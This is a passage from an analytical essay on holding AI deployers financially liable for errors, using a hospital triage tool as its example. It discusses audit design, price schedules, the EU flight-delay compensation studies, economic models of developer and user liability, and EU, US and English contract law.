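An error rate describes one version of the tool, and companies update software often. deVadoss would tie each claim to a frozen configuration, which includes the model version, its instructions, its connected tools and its memory. A digital fingerprint goes on file. The claim ends when the configuration changes or the expiry date passes, and the company then has to make a new claim and pass a new audit. deVadoss would have the platform that hosts the tool check the fingerprint, since a deployer could quietly skip the check.

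The more often a tool is audited, the more likely it is that a bad version will pass by chance. deVadoss simulated histories of 24 successive versions, of which 30% on average were bad, with error rates exactly at the 5% limit. When the auditor applied the same test to every version, at least one bad version passed in 23% of the histories. Halving the permitted chance of wrongly passing a bad version at each new audit reduced that to 1%, but the test soon became so strict that only 21% of good versions passed. Under a compromise called alpha-investing, each pass adds to the allowance for such mistakes and each failure uses some of it up. With this method, 92% of good versions passed and only about 3% of approvals went to bad versions, although at least one bad version still passed in 34% of the histories.

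Billing is simpler, because the company can pay for every error whichever version made it. The old claim should stay in force until the company files a new one, and each error should count against the claim that applied when the tool made it. Otherwise the company could reset its error count after a bad month by releasing a trivial update. The contract could let the company install urgent security fixes under the existing claim without waiting for an audit.

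A new nursing home nearby might change the hospital's mix of patients and raise the tool's error rate through no fault of the company's. A penalty on the declared mix of cases would charge the company for that too. deVadoss's framework has no solution if the tool itself changes who comes to the hospital.

### Signs that someone is gaming the count

A company can honestly reduce its error count by having the tool pass difficult cases to a nurse, and still leave the hospital worse off. Suppose the hardest 10% of cases contain half of the triage tool's errors. Referring them all would halve the bill for errors, but the hospital would need nurses for 10,000 more patients. deVadoss proves that if only the system's failures are counted, withdrawing the system will always score better when its backup makes fewer errors, however expensive the backup is. In one simulation, withdrawing a failing system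 cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But when each backup case was assigned a fifth of the loss from a failure, the total loss was slightly higher than if the system had carried on. The hospital should therefore count referrals along with errors.

Several other patterns should make a hospital suspicious:

- The sealed sample contains more errors than the company's own log would predict.
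- Reported errors fall, but deaths and emergency readmissions among patients whom the tool ranked as non-urgent do not.
- The share of errors that the company classes as minor rises after the price for severe ones goes up.
- Records are missing more often for sampled cases than for others.
- Updates tend to follow bad months or come just before an audit.
- Staff receive bonuses for error-free months, or injured patients receive private settlements that require silence.
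- The count hardly varies. A clinic with 500 cases that reports exactly ten errors year after year is probably not counting.

Most of these warning signs have innocent explanations. The reviewers in British Columbia treated similar signs as evidence of risk and checked the reports of the worker, the employer and the doctor for contradictions. A hospital can likewise compare the company's log with nurses' notes and patients' complaints, and draw a larger sealed sample if they disagree. The contract can also simply count every sampled case without a record as an error.

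## Setting the price per error and how fast it rises

Under the quadratic schedule, a company that claims a 2% error rate pays €6,000 per harmful error. Whether the company claims its true error rate depends on how the price varies between claims, so it would make the same claim if every price in the table were €1,000 higher. But the level of the price determines how hard the company works to prevent errors.

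The standard rule in the economics of law is that a company should expect to pay as much for each error as the error costs the people it harms. Suppose a harmful triage error costs patients an average of €6,000 in extra treatment, lost earnings and suffering. For €2 million a year, the company could run a second check on every patient with chest pain and prevent 500 errors, at €4,000 each. The check would spare patients €3 million of harm. At a price of €6,000 per error, it would also save the company €3 million, so the company would introduce it. The company would reject a second precaution that costs €8,000 per error prevented, which is more than the harm avoided. It would adopt both precautions if the price were €10,000, and neither if the price were €3,000.

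### Errors that nobody finds

If reviewers find only half of the errors, a price of €6,000 costs the company an average of €3,000 per error, so the company drops the chest-pain check. Dividing the harm by the chance of detection corrects this. Here the price becomes €6,000/0.5, or €12,000 for each error found.

The same correction restores the company's claimed error rate, which undercounting would otherwise lower from 2% to 1%. If the hospital doubles the price of each error found and leaves the fee per case unchanged, the company's expected bill is the same as if reviewers found every error, so its cheapest claim is again 2%.

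A sealed audit makes this calculation easy. If the auditor draws 10,000 of the 100,000 cases, reviewers see one error in ten, and the hospital charges ten times the harm for each error they find. If the hospital relies on complaints or staff reports, it has to estimate the chance that an error is found, and that chance can differ between groups of patients. Suppose the hospital finds 80% of the errors among routine patients but only 40% among elderly ones. It finds 55% of all 2,000 errors, so it charges about €10,900 for each one found. The company then expects to pay about €8,700 per error for a routine patient and €4,400 for an elderly one, so it has less reason to fix errors among elderly patients, whom its tool already serves worst. To avoid this, the hospital needs a separate multiplier for each group.

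Multiplying the price also multiplies the cost of false alarms. If reviewers wrongly report an error in 1% of the cases the tool got right, a price of €12,000 adds about €118 per case to the company's bill, nearly as much as the €120 per case it pays for real errors. The company can't reduce the €118 by being more careful, so this charge doesn't make patients safer, but it could make the company give up the contract.

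### Three ways a price can escalate

In contracts and proposals, "escalating" describes prices that rise with the severity of the harm, the total number of errors, or how far errors exceed the claimed rate. These three kinds of escalation have quite different effects.

Pricing errors by severity comes closest to the basic rule. Suppose 1,990 of the triage tool's errors each cause €1,000 of harm and the other ten each cause a death, priced at €1 million in the schedule. The average is almost €6,000. At that single price, the company would spend up to €6,000 to prevent any error, whether it would cause a painful afternoon or a death. Separate prices correct this but make the bill less predictable. The number of deaths would typically vary by about three a year, which changes the bill by €3 million, whereas ordinary variation in the error count at a flat €6,000 changes it by about €265,000.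 Severity prices don't encourage the company to report its error rates honestly unless it states a separate rate for each class of harm.

A price that rises with the total count is harder to justify. Suppose the company pays €4,000 for each of its first 1,000 errors in a year and €8,000 for each one after that. With 2,000 errors, it pays €12 million, an average of €6,000 per error. Even if that average matches the harm each error does, preventing one more error saves the company €8,000, so it will pay for precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. A company with 900 errors saves only €4,000 by preventing one more, so it takes too few precautions. The rising price does nothing to encourage honesty, and it makes sense only if later errors do more damage, perhaps because misranked patients start to block beds that others need.

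The company can also defeat the rising price by splitting the contract. Two subsidiaries that each handle 50,000 cases would make 1,000 errors apiece and pay €4 million each. The total bill would fall from €12 million to €8 million, although the errors would harm the same patients. deVadoss describes a similar trick in certification, where a firm splits one deployment into many to reset its allowance for mistaken approvals. The proposed answer is a single allowance for the whole firm, but the enforcer must then know which firm is behind each deployment. For a price schedule, it is simpler to set the step at an error rate, such as 1% of cases, because each half of a split contract then reaches it at 500 errors.

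The company has a reason to state its error rate accurately only if the price per error rises the further its errors exceed its claim. It gains nothing by splitting in two, since each half needs its own claim. The drawback is that the company may spend too much on preventing errors. If each error beyond the claim costs €9,000 but does €6,000 of harm, a company that has passed its claimed number will spend €8,000 to prevent one.

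### Honesty against care

The quadratic schedule has a deeper version of this problem. If every error does €6,000 of harm, every company should pay €6,000 per error, however accurate its tool is. But the price per error is the slope of the cost curve at the claimed error rate. If that slope is the same everywhere, the curve is a straight line and every claim leads to the same bill, so the company has no reason to claim its true rate.

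To penalize lies, the hospital has to charge different prices per error to companies that claim different error rates. If B is how fast the price changes with the claimed rate, a company that misstates its rate by d loses Bd²/2 per case, while the prices for the true and false claims differ by Bd. The loss is therefore half the misstatement multiplied by the difference in price. If the hospital lowers B to bring the prices closer together, the penalty for a given misstatement falls in the same proportion.

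| | A = €10,000, B = €200,000 | A = €6,400, B = €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per error at a claim of 1% | €8,000 | €6,200 |
| Price per error at a claim of 2% | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Price per error at a claim of 3% | €4,000 | €5,800 |
| Cost per case of a lie of one percentage point | €10 | €1 |

In the left-hand column, a company with a 1% error rate overspends on prevention, while one with a 3% rate ignores worthwhile precautions that cost €5,000 per error, so companies with the worst tools have the weakest incentive to improve them. The right-hand column nearly removes that distortion, but even a small reward for claiming higher accuracy can then lead a company to understate its error rate. If each percentage point of claimed accuracy earns the triage company €5 a case in extra sales, as in the earlier example, it does best by claiming an error rate of zero.

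Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed a related conflict in 1986, in a theory of how to regulate a monopoly whose costs the regulator can observe but not predict. The regulator offers a menu of contracts. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price and keeps everything it saves, so it makes the full effort to cut costs. Less efficient firms choose contracts that reimburse part of their costs, and so make less effort. The regulator accepts this because giving them stronger incentives would mean leaving larger profits to the efficient firms. Ofgem's scheme similarly gave companies that forecast higher costs a lower share of their savings. A hospital that did the same would set the price at €6,000 for the lowest claim and lower it for higher claims. No company would then overspend, but all except the best would make too little effort.

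The triage hospital can escape most of the conflict, because it sees 100,000 cases a year and does not have to price each one separately. Let x be the share of the year's cases that turn out to be harmful errors, and charge, per case,

€6,000 × x + B(r − x)²/2.

The first part is a flat price equal to the harm, and the second is a penalty for the gap between the claimed error rate and the year's result. With B at €200,000, a company that lies about its rate by one percentage point still pays €10 a case, while an honest company pays only about two cents a case for chance variation. As long as the company has predicted its rate correctly, one more error costs it about €6,000, whatever rate it claimed.

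Weitzman's scheme has the same property on average. Rearranging his condition for the best claim gives β = qα + (1 − q)γ, where the right-hand side is the company's expected cost of one more error. Setting β at €6,000 therefore gives the right incentive for care to every company that claims its best number.

The remaining conflict affects companies that misjudge their own error rates. Under the formula above, one more error costs €6,000 + B(x − r). A company that claimed 2% pays €8,000 for another error if it is running at 3%, and €4,000 if it is running at 1%. The hospital also can't raise B without limit, because at €2 million, a company running more than 0.3 percentage points below its claim would save money by making another error.

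### Fixed payments for late flights

No AI deployer has yet worked under such a schedule, so the best natural test of whether one produces care is the European Union's compensation for late flights. Under Regulation 261/2004, a passenger who reaches the final destination at least three hours late can claim €250 for a flight of up to 1,500 km, €400 for most medium distances and €600 for the longest. The airline owes nothing if it proves extraordinary circumstances, such as a volcanic eruption. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski (2018), in *Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality*, point out that the ticket price doesn't limit the payment and that airlines can't contract out of it. They put the cost to airlines at over 0.6% of revenue. Airlines make no prior claim about their punctuality under these rules, so the scheme can test whether fixed prices produce care but not whether they produce honesty.

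The two economists used a gap in the rules. The regulation covers all flights leaving the EU, but it covers flights into the EU only if an EU airline operates them. On a flight from New York to Paris, a European airline would owe compensation for a long delay and an American one would not, while on the way back both would. The economists collected scheduled and actual times for all commercial flights on the 15 busiest airport pairs linking the EU with other countries, and for some unregulated routes, from November 2016 to July 2017. They compared flights with and without the liability, controlling for differences between airlines, conditions on each route at each time, and whether the airline was flying from its own hub.

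The published version, *Can consumer rights improve on-time performance?* (Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski, 2023), found that regulated flights were 5% more likely to arrive on time and that their average arrival delay was almost four minutes shorter. The 2018 brief reports that departure delays fell by 4.9 minutes, compared with an average delay of about ten minutes on international routes. Airlines are therefore unlikely to have simply padded their timetables, which would improve arrivals but not departures. The reduction in delay ranged from 2.5 minutes on the most competitive routes to 7.8 on the least competitive.

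Airlines dispute that the scheme works. Writing for the airline association IATA, Reynaert (2025) argues in *APRA Report Relies on Flawed Comparators and Ignores Long-Term Delay Trends* that European delays have risen despite the regulation, because of crowded airspace and air traffic control. He is criticizing a later report that Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski wrote for an association of claims companies, according to SkyRefund (2025), itself a claims company. The rising trend may well refute a simple comparison over time, but it doesn't undermine the study of the coverage gap, because the regulated and unregulated flights in that study used the same congested airports in the same months.

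Reynaert's point about responsibility is stronger. Charging an airline for a delay that only air traffic control could have prevented doesn't make the airline more careful. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski agree about events such as volcanic eruptions. Reynaert also cites a forecast that the rules would cost airlines €8 billion by 2025, or €8 per passenger. That figure alone doesn't show that the price is too high, since much of the money goes to passengers who lost half a day.

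### Just under three hours

A threshold makes the penalty jump all at once. For a 2,000-km flight with 180 passengers, reaching a three-hour delay could cost the airline €72,000, and the next several hours add no further compensation. Airlines therefore have a strong reason to prevent further delay to a flight that is 170 minutes late, but only a weak reason to help one that is already four hours late. Reynaert confirms that operations centres give priority to flights close to the cutoff.

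Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski saw no such threshold effect. They think airlines try to run every flight on time because a short delay can make passengers miss a connection and arrive many hours late. *Quality Regulation and Unexpected Gaming*, which also compares flights with and without the liability, has less favorable results. The share of flights more than three hours late fell by 0.3 percentage points, or 20%, but the share less than 15 minutes late also fell, by 3.6 points, or 5%. Out of 1,000 flights, that is about three fewer very long delays and 36 fewer punctual arrivals. The paper attributes this to the way airlines manage delays, which could include taking an aircraft from a punctual flight and using it for a late one.

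In both studies the rules reduce some delays, but the results on punctuality conflict. The samples may explain this, since Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski looked mainly at busy intercontinental routes, where connections matter most. The paper on gaming also finds that the effect it reports spilled over to routes where the rules treated all airlines the same, which makes any comparison group less reliable.

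There is little direct evidence that European airlines hold delays just below three hours. Australian Frequent Flyer's *Europe's Surprising Flight Delay Trend* describes a flight from Amsterdam to Lisbon that landed just inside the limit, but a traveller's anecdotes can't show how common this is. American evidence is more systematic. The US government ranks airlines by the share of flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late, which gives them an incentive to concentrate on flights near that threshold. *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2015) found that airlines differ in how they respond to this incentive. The US also fines airlines that keep domestic passengers on a grounded aircraft for more than three hours. Ehime University's *Are Penalties a Deterrent or a "Price"?* (2026) summarises research by Fukui, Dresner and Miyoshi,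 who found modest and often temporary improvements after airlines were fined. Their unfinished follow-up work suggests that ground delays of slightly less than three hours may become more common.

A triage schedule that charged only when a misranked patient waited over three hours would encourage the same behaviour. The company could tune the tool to move patients up the queue at two hours and 50 minutes by making others wait longer. A price that rises steadily with the wait avoids the sudden jump at three hours but makes the table more complicated.

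The EU has decided to keep its three-hour cliff for flight-delay compensation. In 2013 the European Commission proposed raising the threshold to between five and nine hours, depending on distance. According to Kiss (2026), in *Air passenger rights*, national governments then blocked the reform for more than a decade, partly because they couldn't agree on the threshold. The version that passed, by a vote of 646 to 12 in July 2026 (European Parliament, *Air passenger rights*, 2026), leaves both the threshold and the amounts of €250, €400 and €600 unchanged. On the longest journeys, airlines may halve the payment if the delay lasts no more than four hours, which splits one large step into two smaller ones. According to SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 22 October 2026, and most of its rules apply from 23 October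 2027.

Airlines will also have to tell passengers within 96 hours how to claim. SkyRefund's lawyers object that this duty applies only when the airline accepts that the delay might qualify. A triage contract would have the same loophole if the company decided which patients to notify.

### When the deployer walks away

A company can avoid paying for errors by withdrawing the tool. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of European Air Passenger Rights* (Reynaert, 2026) says that three hours is often too little time to bring in a relief aircraft, so airlines cancel the flight and pay compensation to avoid the mounting costs of a longer delay. Most travellers would rather arrive late than have their flight cancelled. Fukui and colleagues likewise found that some American airlines cancelled more flights after penalties for tarmac delays. ERA, a lobby for regional airlines, cites Tus Airways, which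 paid €950,000 in compensation in 2018 on a turnover of €18 million and cut routes the following year. ERA has reason to choose a striking case, and some of those routes may have been so unreliable that dropping them was right.

Whether withdrawal does harm depends on what replaces the tool. In deVadoss's simulations, switching to a backup that made fewer errors could still raise the total loss, because the backup cost more to run. This happens whenever the backup's extra cost per case is greater than the harm it prevents per case, which is the difference in error rates multiplied by the harm from one error. Suppose the triage tool errs in 2% of cases, nurses working alone would err in 1%, and each error does €6,000 of harm. The nurses would then prevent an average of €60 of harm per case, so the hospital should replace the tool if they cost an extra €40 per case, but not if they cost an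 extra €80.

Human staff can also be worse than the tool. Suppose the nurses would misrank 3% of patients. At €6,000 per error, the company owes an average of €120 a case. If the hospital pays it €100 a case, the company leaves, and harmful errors rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. This happens even though the price per error is correct, because the company pays for every error its tool makes but gets nothing for the errors it prevents, and nobody pays for the nurses' errors.

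The hospital can fix this with a credit equal to the harm its staff would have caused, here 3% of €6,000, or €180 a case. The company still saves €6,000 by preventing an error, so it takes as much care as before. When the fee also matches what the hospital saves on nurses, the company will stay only if its tool does more good than it costs to run. The hospital must calculate the credit from its own records from before the tool arrived, audited in the same way, and not from the company's claim.

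### Who should receive the money

The company's payment need not equal the patient's compensation. Compensation should match the patient's loss, while the payment needed to make the company take the right amount of care may be many times larger. In a sealed audit of 400 cases, the company owes €1.5 million for each error found. Giving all of that to the patient in the sample would be absurd, especially as the 249 other victims whom that patient represents would get nothing.

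Paying victims still has a large practical advantage in that it gives someone a reason to enforce the schedule. Unlike American tarmac fines, which go to the government, European flight compensation goes to passengers. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski argue that its generous amounts made it worthwhile for claims agencies to pursue airlines in return for a share. Reynaert calls such firms "claim farms" and complains that they take a cut of money meant for travellers. Even with their help, many passengers get nothing. The Connexion's *Over one million in France miss out on flight delay compensation* reports an estimate by AirHelp, another claims company, that airlines failed to compensate 1.3 million of the 2.5 million eligible passengers on flights to or from France in 2024. If that is right, a nominal €250 payment cost airlines an average of about €120 per eligible passenger.

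Triage patients, unlike air passengers who arrive late, may not know that an error has affected them. The hospital could pay each patient whom the reviewers identify the actual loss, €6,000 on average, and put the rest into an independent fund. The fund could compensate patients outside the sample who later come forward with a valid claim. Surcharges for misstating the error rate should also go into the fund, since they don't correspond to any particular patient's injury. The hospital should not keep the money, because it would then profit when its nurses failed to catch the tool's mistakes.

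However, splitting the payment gives the company and the patient a reason to make a private deal. If an error costs the company €12,000 when a patient reports it, but the patient receives only €6,000, the company can pay the patient €8,000 not to report it and both are better off. The larger the fund's share, the less the hospital can rely on patients to report errors, though reviewers who draw cases from its records can still find them.

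## Deciding who pays and whether the law will enforce it

So far, the company that runs the triage tool has paid for every error. But if it licenses the underlying model from a separate developer, and a nurse acts on each ranking, the hospital could try to charge the company, the developer or the nurse.

| | Knows the error rate? | Can lower it? | Can pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | On its own tests, but not for this hospital's patients | Yes, by improving the model for every customer | Usually |
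| Company (deployer) | Yes, if it tracks what happens to patients | Yes, through updates, settings and extra checks | Depends on its size |
| Nurse | No, because nurses seldom learn how patients fared later | Only one case at a time | No |

If 20 nurses share the year's 100,000 cases, each will encounter about 100 of the tool's errors. If nurses had to pay €6,000 per error, each would owe about €600,000 a year, so none would agree to use the tool. The developer is usually richer, but the students who developed Workado's text detector could hardly have paid for its mistakes.

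Charging the company can also give the developer a reason to improve the model. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would save the company €60 a case, or €6 million a year, so the company would pay the developer up to that much more for the better model. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, prove that if everyone can see how accurate an AI system is, making its user liable leads the developer to invest the right amount and the user to take the right amount of care. If only the developer knows the accuracy, it gets the same price whether or not it improves the model, so it invests nothing.

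Users may also believe a model is better than it is. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) considers an AI that predicts the facts of a case and a user who judges what to do about them. Making the user fully liable is best if the user knows the AI's accuracy, but a user who overestimates it pays too much for the AI and thinks too little about each case. If the triage company believes that a model with a 2% error rate errs in only 1% of cases, it overvalues the model by €60 a case. Charging the developer half of the €6,000 would reduce that to €30. Sharing liability in this way usually brings the developer's choice of accuracy closer to the ideal, and under some conditions it also makes the user more careful.

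### When the developer pays

De Chiara and colleagues also examine what happens when the developer pays for all harm that follows from its system's advice. Their model fits a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home, which saves money but harms the patient if they are ill. The AI's advice is either sound or no better than a coin toss, and the doctor can pay for a check that exposes most of the unsound advice.

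A doctor who is liable will check the AI's advice whenever checking is worth its cost. If the developer is liable instead, the doctor can follow the advice without checking it, and the developer pays for any harm. But the developer then has a reason to make the AI give sound advice more often. The table applies the paper's formulas to the values in its numerical illustration. "Reliability" is the share of advice that is sound, and "net value" is what the doctor and developer gain together after paying for all harm.

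| Reliability before investment | Who is liable | Reliability after investment | Decisions that cause harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doctor | 60% | 1.2% | 1.43 |
| 60% | Developer | 72% | 4.2% | 1.38 |
| 80% | Doctor | 80% | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | 1.6% | 2.19 |

In both cases, making the developer liable produces a better system but more harm, because nobody checks the system's advice. Developer liability still has the higher net value once the starting reliability exceeds about 65%, because checks cost money and lead the doctor to discard unsound advice that happened to be right. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. However, in their measure, a harmed patient who receives full compensation is no worse off, which is hard to accept when a triage error can kill.

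Developer liability can also reduce the use of AI. Compensation from the developer doesn't repair a doctor's reputation. A doctor who cares a great deal about their reputation may avoid a mediocre system altogether if they expect that they wouldn't bother to check its output. The same doctor might use the system if they were personally liable, knowing that the threat of damages would make checking worthwhile.

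Better checking can also lead a liable developer to invest less in reliability. If doctors catch 80% of unsound advice, the developer gains only a fifth as much from each improvement as it would if they caught none. De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which users escape liability if they checked the output. Users then check too much, sometimes only to shift the blame. The hospital would also have to prove that a nurse had reviewed a ranking and not just clicked "approve".

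### When the doctor pays

The United States already imposes some liability when doctors use AI. A 2024 federal rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through clinical algorithms, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of such discrimination. The government declined to make providers strictly liable, and a later executive order directed agencies to give lower priority to some discrimination cases.

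*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models how such a rule affects both the doctor and the developer. The developer earns a fee each time the doctor consults its AI, and chooses how accurate to make it for each of two groups of patients, one of which is disadvantaged. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for instance because there is less data about its members. If the AI is less accurate for that group and the doctor follows a wrong recommendation for one of its members, the doctor is liable. The model leaves out ordinary malpractice.

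At first, higher liability makes the doctor consult the AI less often for disadvantaged patients. The developer loses fees, so it improves the AI's accuracy for those patients. Beyond a certain point, the improvement outweighs the doctor's fear of liability, and use starts to rise again. If liability rises further still, the developer switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes this type of liability.

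The table uses illustrative values in the paper's formulas and assumes the disadvantaged group is half the size of the other. It expresses liability, weighted by how much the doctor cares about it, as a share of the benefit of correct treatment.

| Liability | Accuracy, advantaged group | Accuracy, disadvantaged group | Disadvantaged cases in which the doctor uses the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% | 38% |
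| 25% | 95% | 75% | 35.5% |
| 28% or more | 82% | 82% | 62% |

The formulas imply that when use later recovers, it falls by at most about four percentage points before the turning point. The switch to equal accuracy has a much larger effect, but the developer equalizes accuracy mainly by making the AI worse for the advantaged group. If the developer earns too little per use, use does not recover before the switch, and the developer may give up on disadvantaged patients instead.

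More use of the AI is not always better, because doctors in the model also earn money from using it and may consult it when it adds little. Luan and colleagues prove that forcing developers to offer equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off.

A price on every triage error would still apply after the tool became equally accurate for all patients, so the sudden jump in the last row would not occur. But the two opposing forces would remain. If nurses had to pay, they would have reason to ignore the tool for elderly patients, whom it misranks 5% of the time. The developer would work on that weakness only if losing that use cost it more than improving the tool.

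### Passing the bill up the chain

The hospital should probably charge the company, which sees the results and controls how the tool runs. The company will then want its own schedule from the developer. They can divide the claim according to what each knows. The developer could claim an error rate of 1% for routine patients and 5% for elderly ones, while the company predicts how many of each will arrive. If the company predicts that a quarter of patients will be elderly, the expected overall rate is 2%. If 35% are elderly instead, the overall rate is 2.4%, but the developer's claims are still true and the company pays for its wrong forecast.

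Dividing the price between the developer and the company using its model is harder. If the developer reimburses the full €6,000 for each error, the company saves nothing by catching the model's mistakes. If each pays €3,000, neither will spend €4,000 to prevent an error that does €6,000 of harm. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that this problem is general: when a team's members share exactly what they jointly produce, they can't all have the full incentive to make an effort. One solution is for both to pay €6,000, with the company's money going to the patient and the developer's to an independent fund. Lump-sum refunds could keep the contracts affordable, but charging twice the harm for each error could create legal trouble.

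Developers may also refuse. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in favour of dividing AI risks by contract, predicts that an AI company will cover far less risk for a hospital than for a florist. It suggests that AI systems could negotiate terms for each use, and that developers who took part would gain protection from lawsuits. A reader replied that the main dispute concerns injured outsiders, who have no contract with the developer. The essay allows for contracts that compensate outsiders, but a triage patient would not take part in negotiating them.

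Some developers do accept recourse. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the developer to preventing the problem. If the triage company can't get a similar promise, it can learn something about the model from the refusal, although the developer may have refused because it doesn't trust the company to use the model properly.

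### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to state an error rate. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to include its accuracy and the metrics used to assess it. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes systems for emergency patient triage. The duty falls on the "provider", which is normally the developer, but a company that sells a high-risk system under its own name also counts as a provider. So the triage company may have to declare the accuracy itself.

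It will have more time to do so than the Act originally allowed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028, and the National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. Triage software can be a medical device, so the company should find out early which date applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Standards matter here because, without them, a provider could choose a measure of accuracy that makes its system look better.

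A provider that breaks the Act's accuracy rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't set a price for each error or a formula tying the fine to the gap between the declared and true error rates. A hospital could tie payment to that gap by writing the declared figure into its contract as the claimed error rate, provided the figure measures harmful errors among the hospital's own patients rather than general accuracy.

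Compensation for victims comes under a different law, the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In technically complex cases, a court may presume the defect, the causal link, or both. Makers of defective components can be liable too, and no manufacturer can use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

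Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A triage tool that performs exactly as declared might not be defective, even when it harms somebody. However, courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a false claim of a 1% error rate could make a defect easier to prove. This gives companies some reason not to understate their error rates, but a much vaguer one than a price schedule would. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and it generally doesn't apply to a hospital that only uses the tool.

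A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue over someone's fault, including a deployer's. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. Obidzinski and Oytana note that the proposal was dropped in February 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the European Parliament is split over whether to try again.

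### American proposals

In the United States, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would leave stronger state laws in place. Another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for injured third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

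Neither proposal is law, and the published accounts mention no fixed price per error. Both would move liability towards the developer. The models above suggest that this makes sense when users can't judge a system's accuracy, but could weaken supervision in a hospital. For now, a triage schedule would have to rest on a contract, and courts don't enforce every payment a contract specifies.

### When a price becomes a penalty

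English courts refuse to enforce a sum payable for breaking a contract if it amounts to a penalty. For most of the twentieth century, they asked whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced this with a more lenient test. A clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other side has in seeing the contract performed. The court added that when well-advised parties with similar bargaining power have negotiated a clause, courts will usually assume the parties knew what was reasonable.

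In a second case decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis for staying 56 minutes too long in a free car park. His overstay had cost the car park's operator nothing directly, but the court found that the operator's legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other drivers justified the charge. A hospital has at least as good an interest in knowing its triage tool's error rate before it decides how many nurses to employ.

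American courts generally apply a stricter test, although the details vary by state. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, allows a fixed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. Courts may therefore refuse to enforce a payment that is useful mainly as a deterrent.

A price of €6,000 for each harmful error should pass both tests if €6,000 is a fair estimate of the average harm. Other parts of the schedule are more exposed:

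- **One price for all errors.** Courts have long distrusted clauses that charge the same sum for trivial and serious breaches. Separate prices for a painful afternoon and a death are easier to defend.
- **The surcharge for a false claim.** Under the quadratic schedule, claiming 1% when the true rate is 2% costs the company €1 million a year. An American court would want to know what the hospital loses by relying on the false figure, such as the cost of emergency staff. Because the surcharge quadruples when the gap doubles, the hospital should also be able to explain why its losses grow that fast.
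- **Multipliers.** In a 400-case audit, each error found adds €1.5 million to the bill. As a charge for a single error, this looks absurd. The contract should instead describe the audit as a way to estimate the year's total number of errors, each priced at €6,000.
- **Payments to an outside fund.** If the company and the developer both pay the full harm, a court may see the second payment as punishment. A developer might agree to it, then challenge it when the first large bill arrives.

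The patient suffers most of the loss, not the hospital that signs the contract. An American court might therefore find that a broken promise cost the hospital much less than €6,000. If the contract also requires the hospital to pay €6,000 to each injured patient the reviewers identify, the payment the hospital receives matches a real loss of its own.

### Drafting the schedule as a price

In English law, the rule against penalties applies only to sums that become due when somebody breaks the contract, so the menu of contracts can fall outside it. The company would choose a pricing plan, for example €40 a case plus €6,000 per error, and errors would not count as a breach. They would only affect the price of the service, as mileage affects the price of a rental car.

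Courts look at what a clause does, so its label alone won't make it enforceable. The plans must be real alternatives that a sensible company might choose. American courts similarly distinguish a penalty from a choice between two ways of performing a contract. The disadvantage for the hospital is that if errors aren't a breach, it can't end the contract because of them unless a separate clause allows it to, perhaps when the error rate exceeds 5%.

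The formula that charges a flat €6,000 plus a penalty for the gap between the claim and the year's result is harder to present as a price, because the penalty is openly a charge for having made a wrong claim. The formula gives the company better incentives to prevent errors, but the hospital has to weigh that against the greater risk that a court will strike out the penalty. The hospital should at least keep the calculations behind the figures and state that the €6,000 remains payable if a court strikes out the penalty.

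A legislature could avoid these problems by imposing the schedule itself, since the rule against penalties applies to sums the parties agreed on. The EU's fixed compensation for late flights works this way, and passengers don't have to prove a loss. A statute could also give patients a direct right to payment and stop developers from opting out.

Constitutional limits would still apply, but they can allow awards much larger than the loss. In 1919 the US Supreme Court upheld a $75 award against a railway that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents. The more practical drawback is that a statute can't easily be fitted to each hospital or updated. The basic amounts for flight delays have not changed since 2004, while a contract can set new prices whenever it is renewed.

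## What caps and insolvency do to claims and to safety spending

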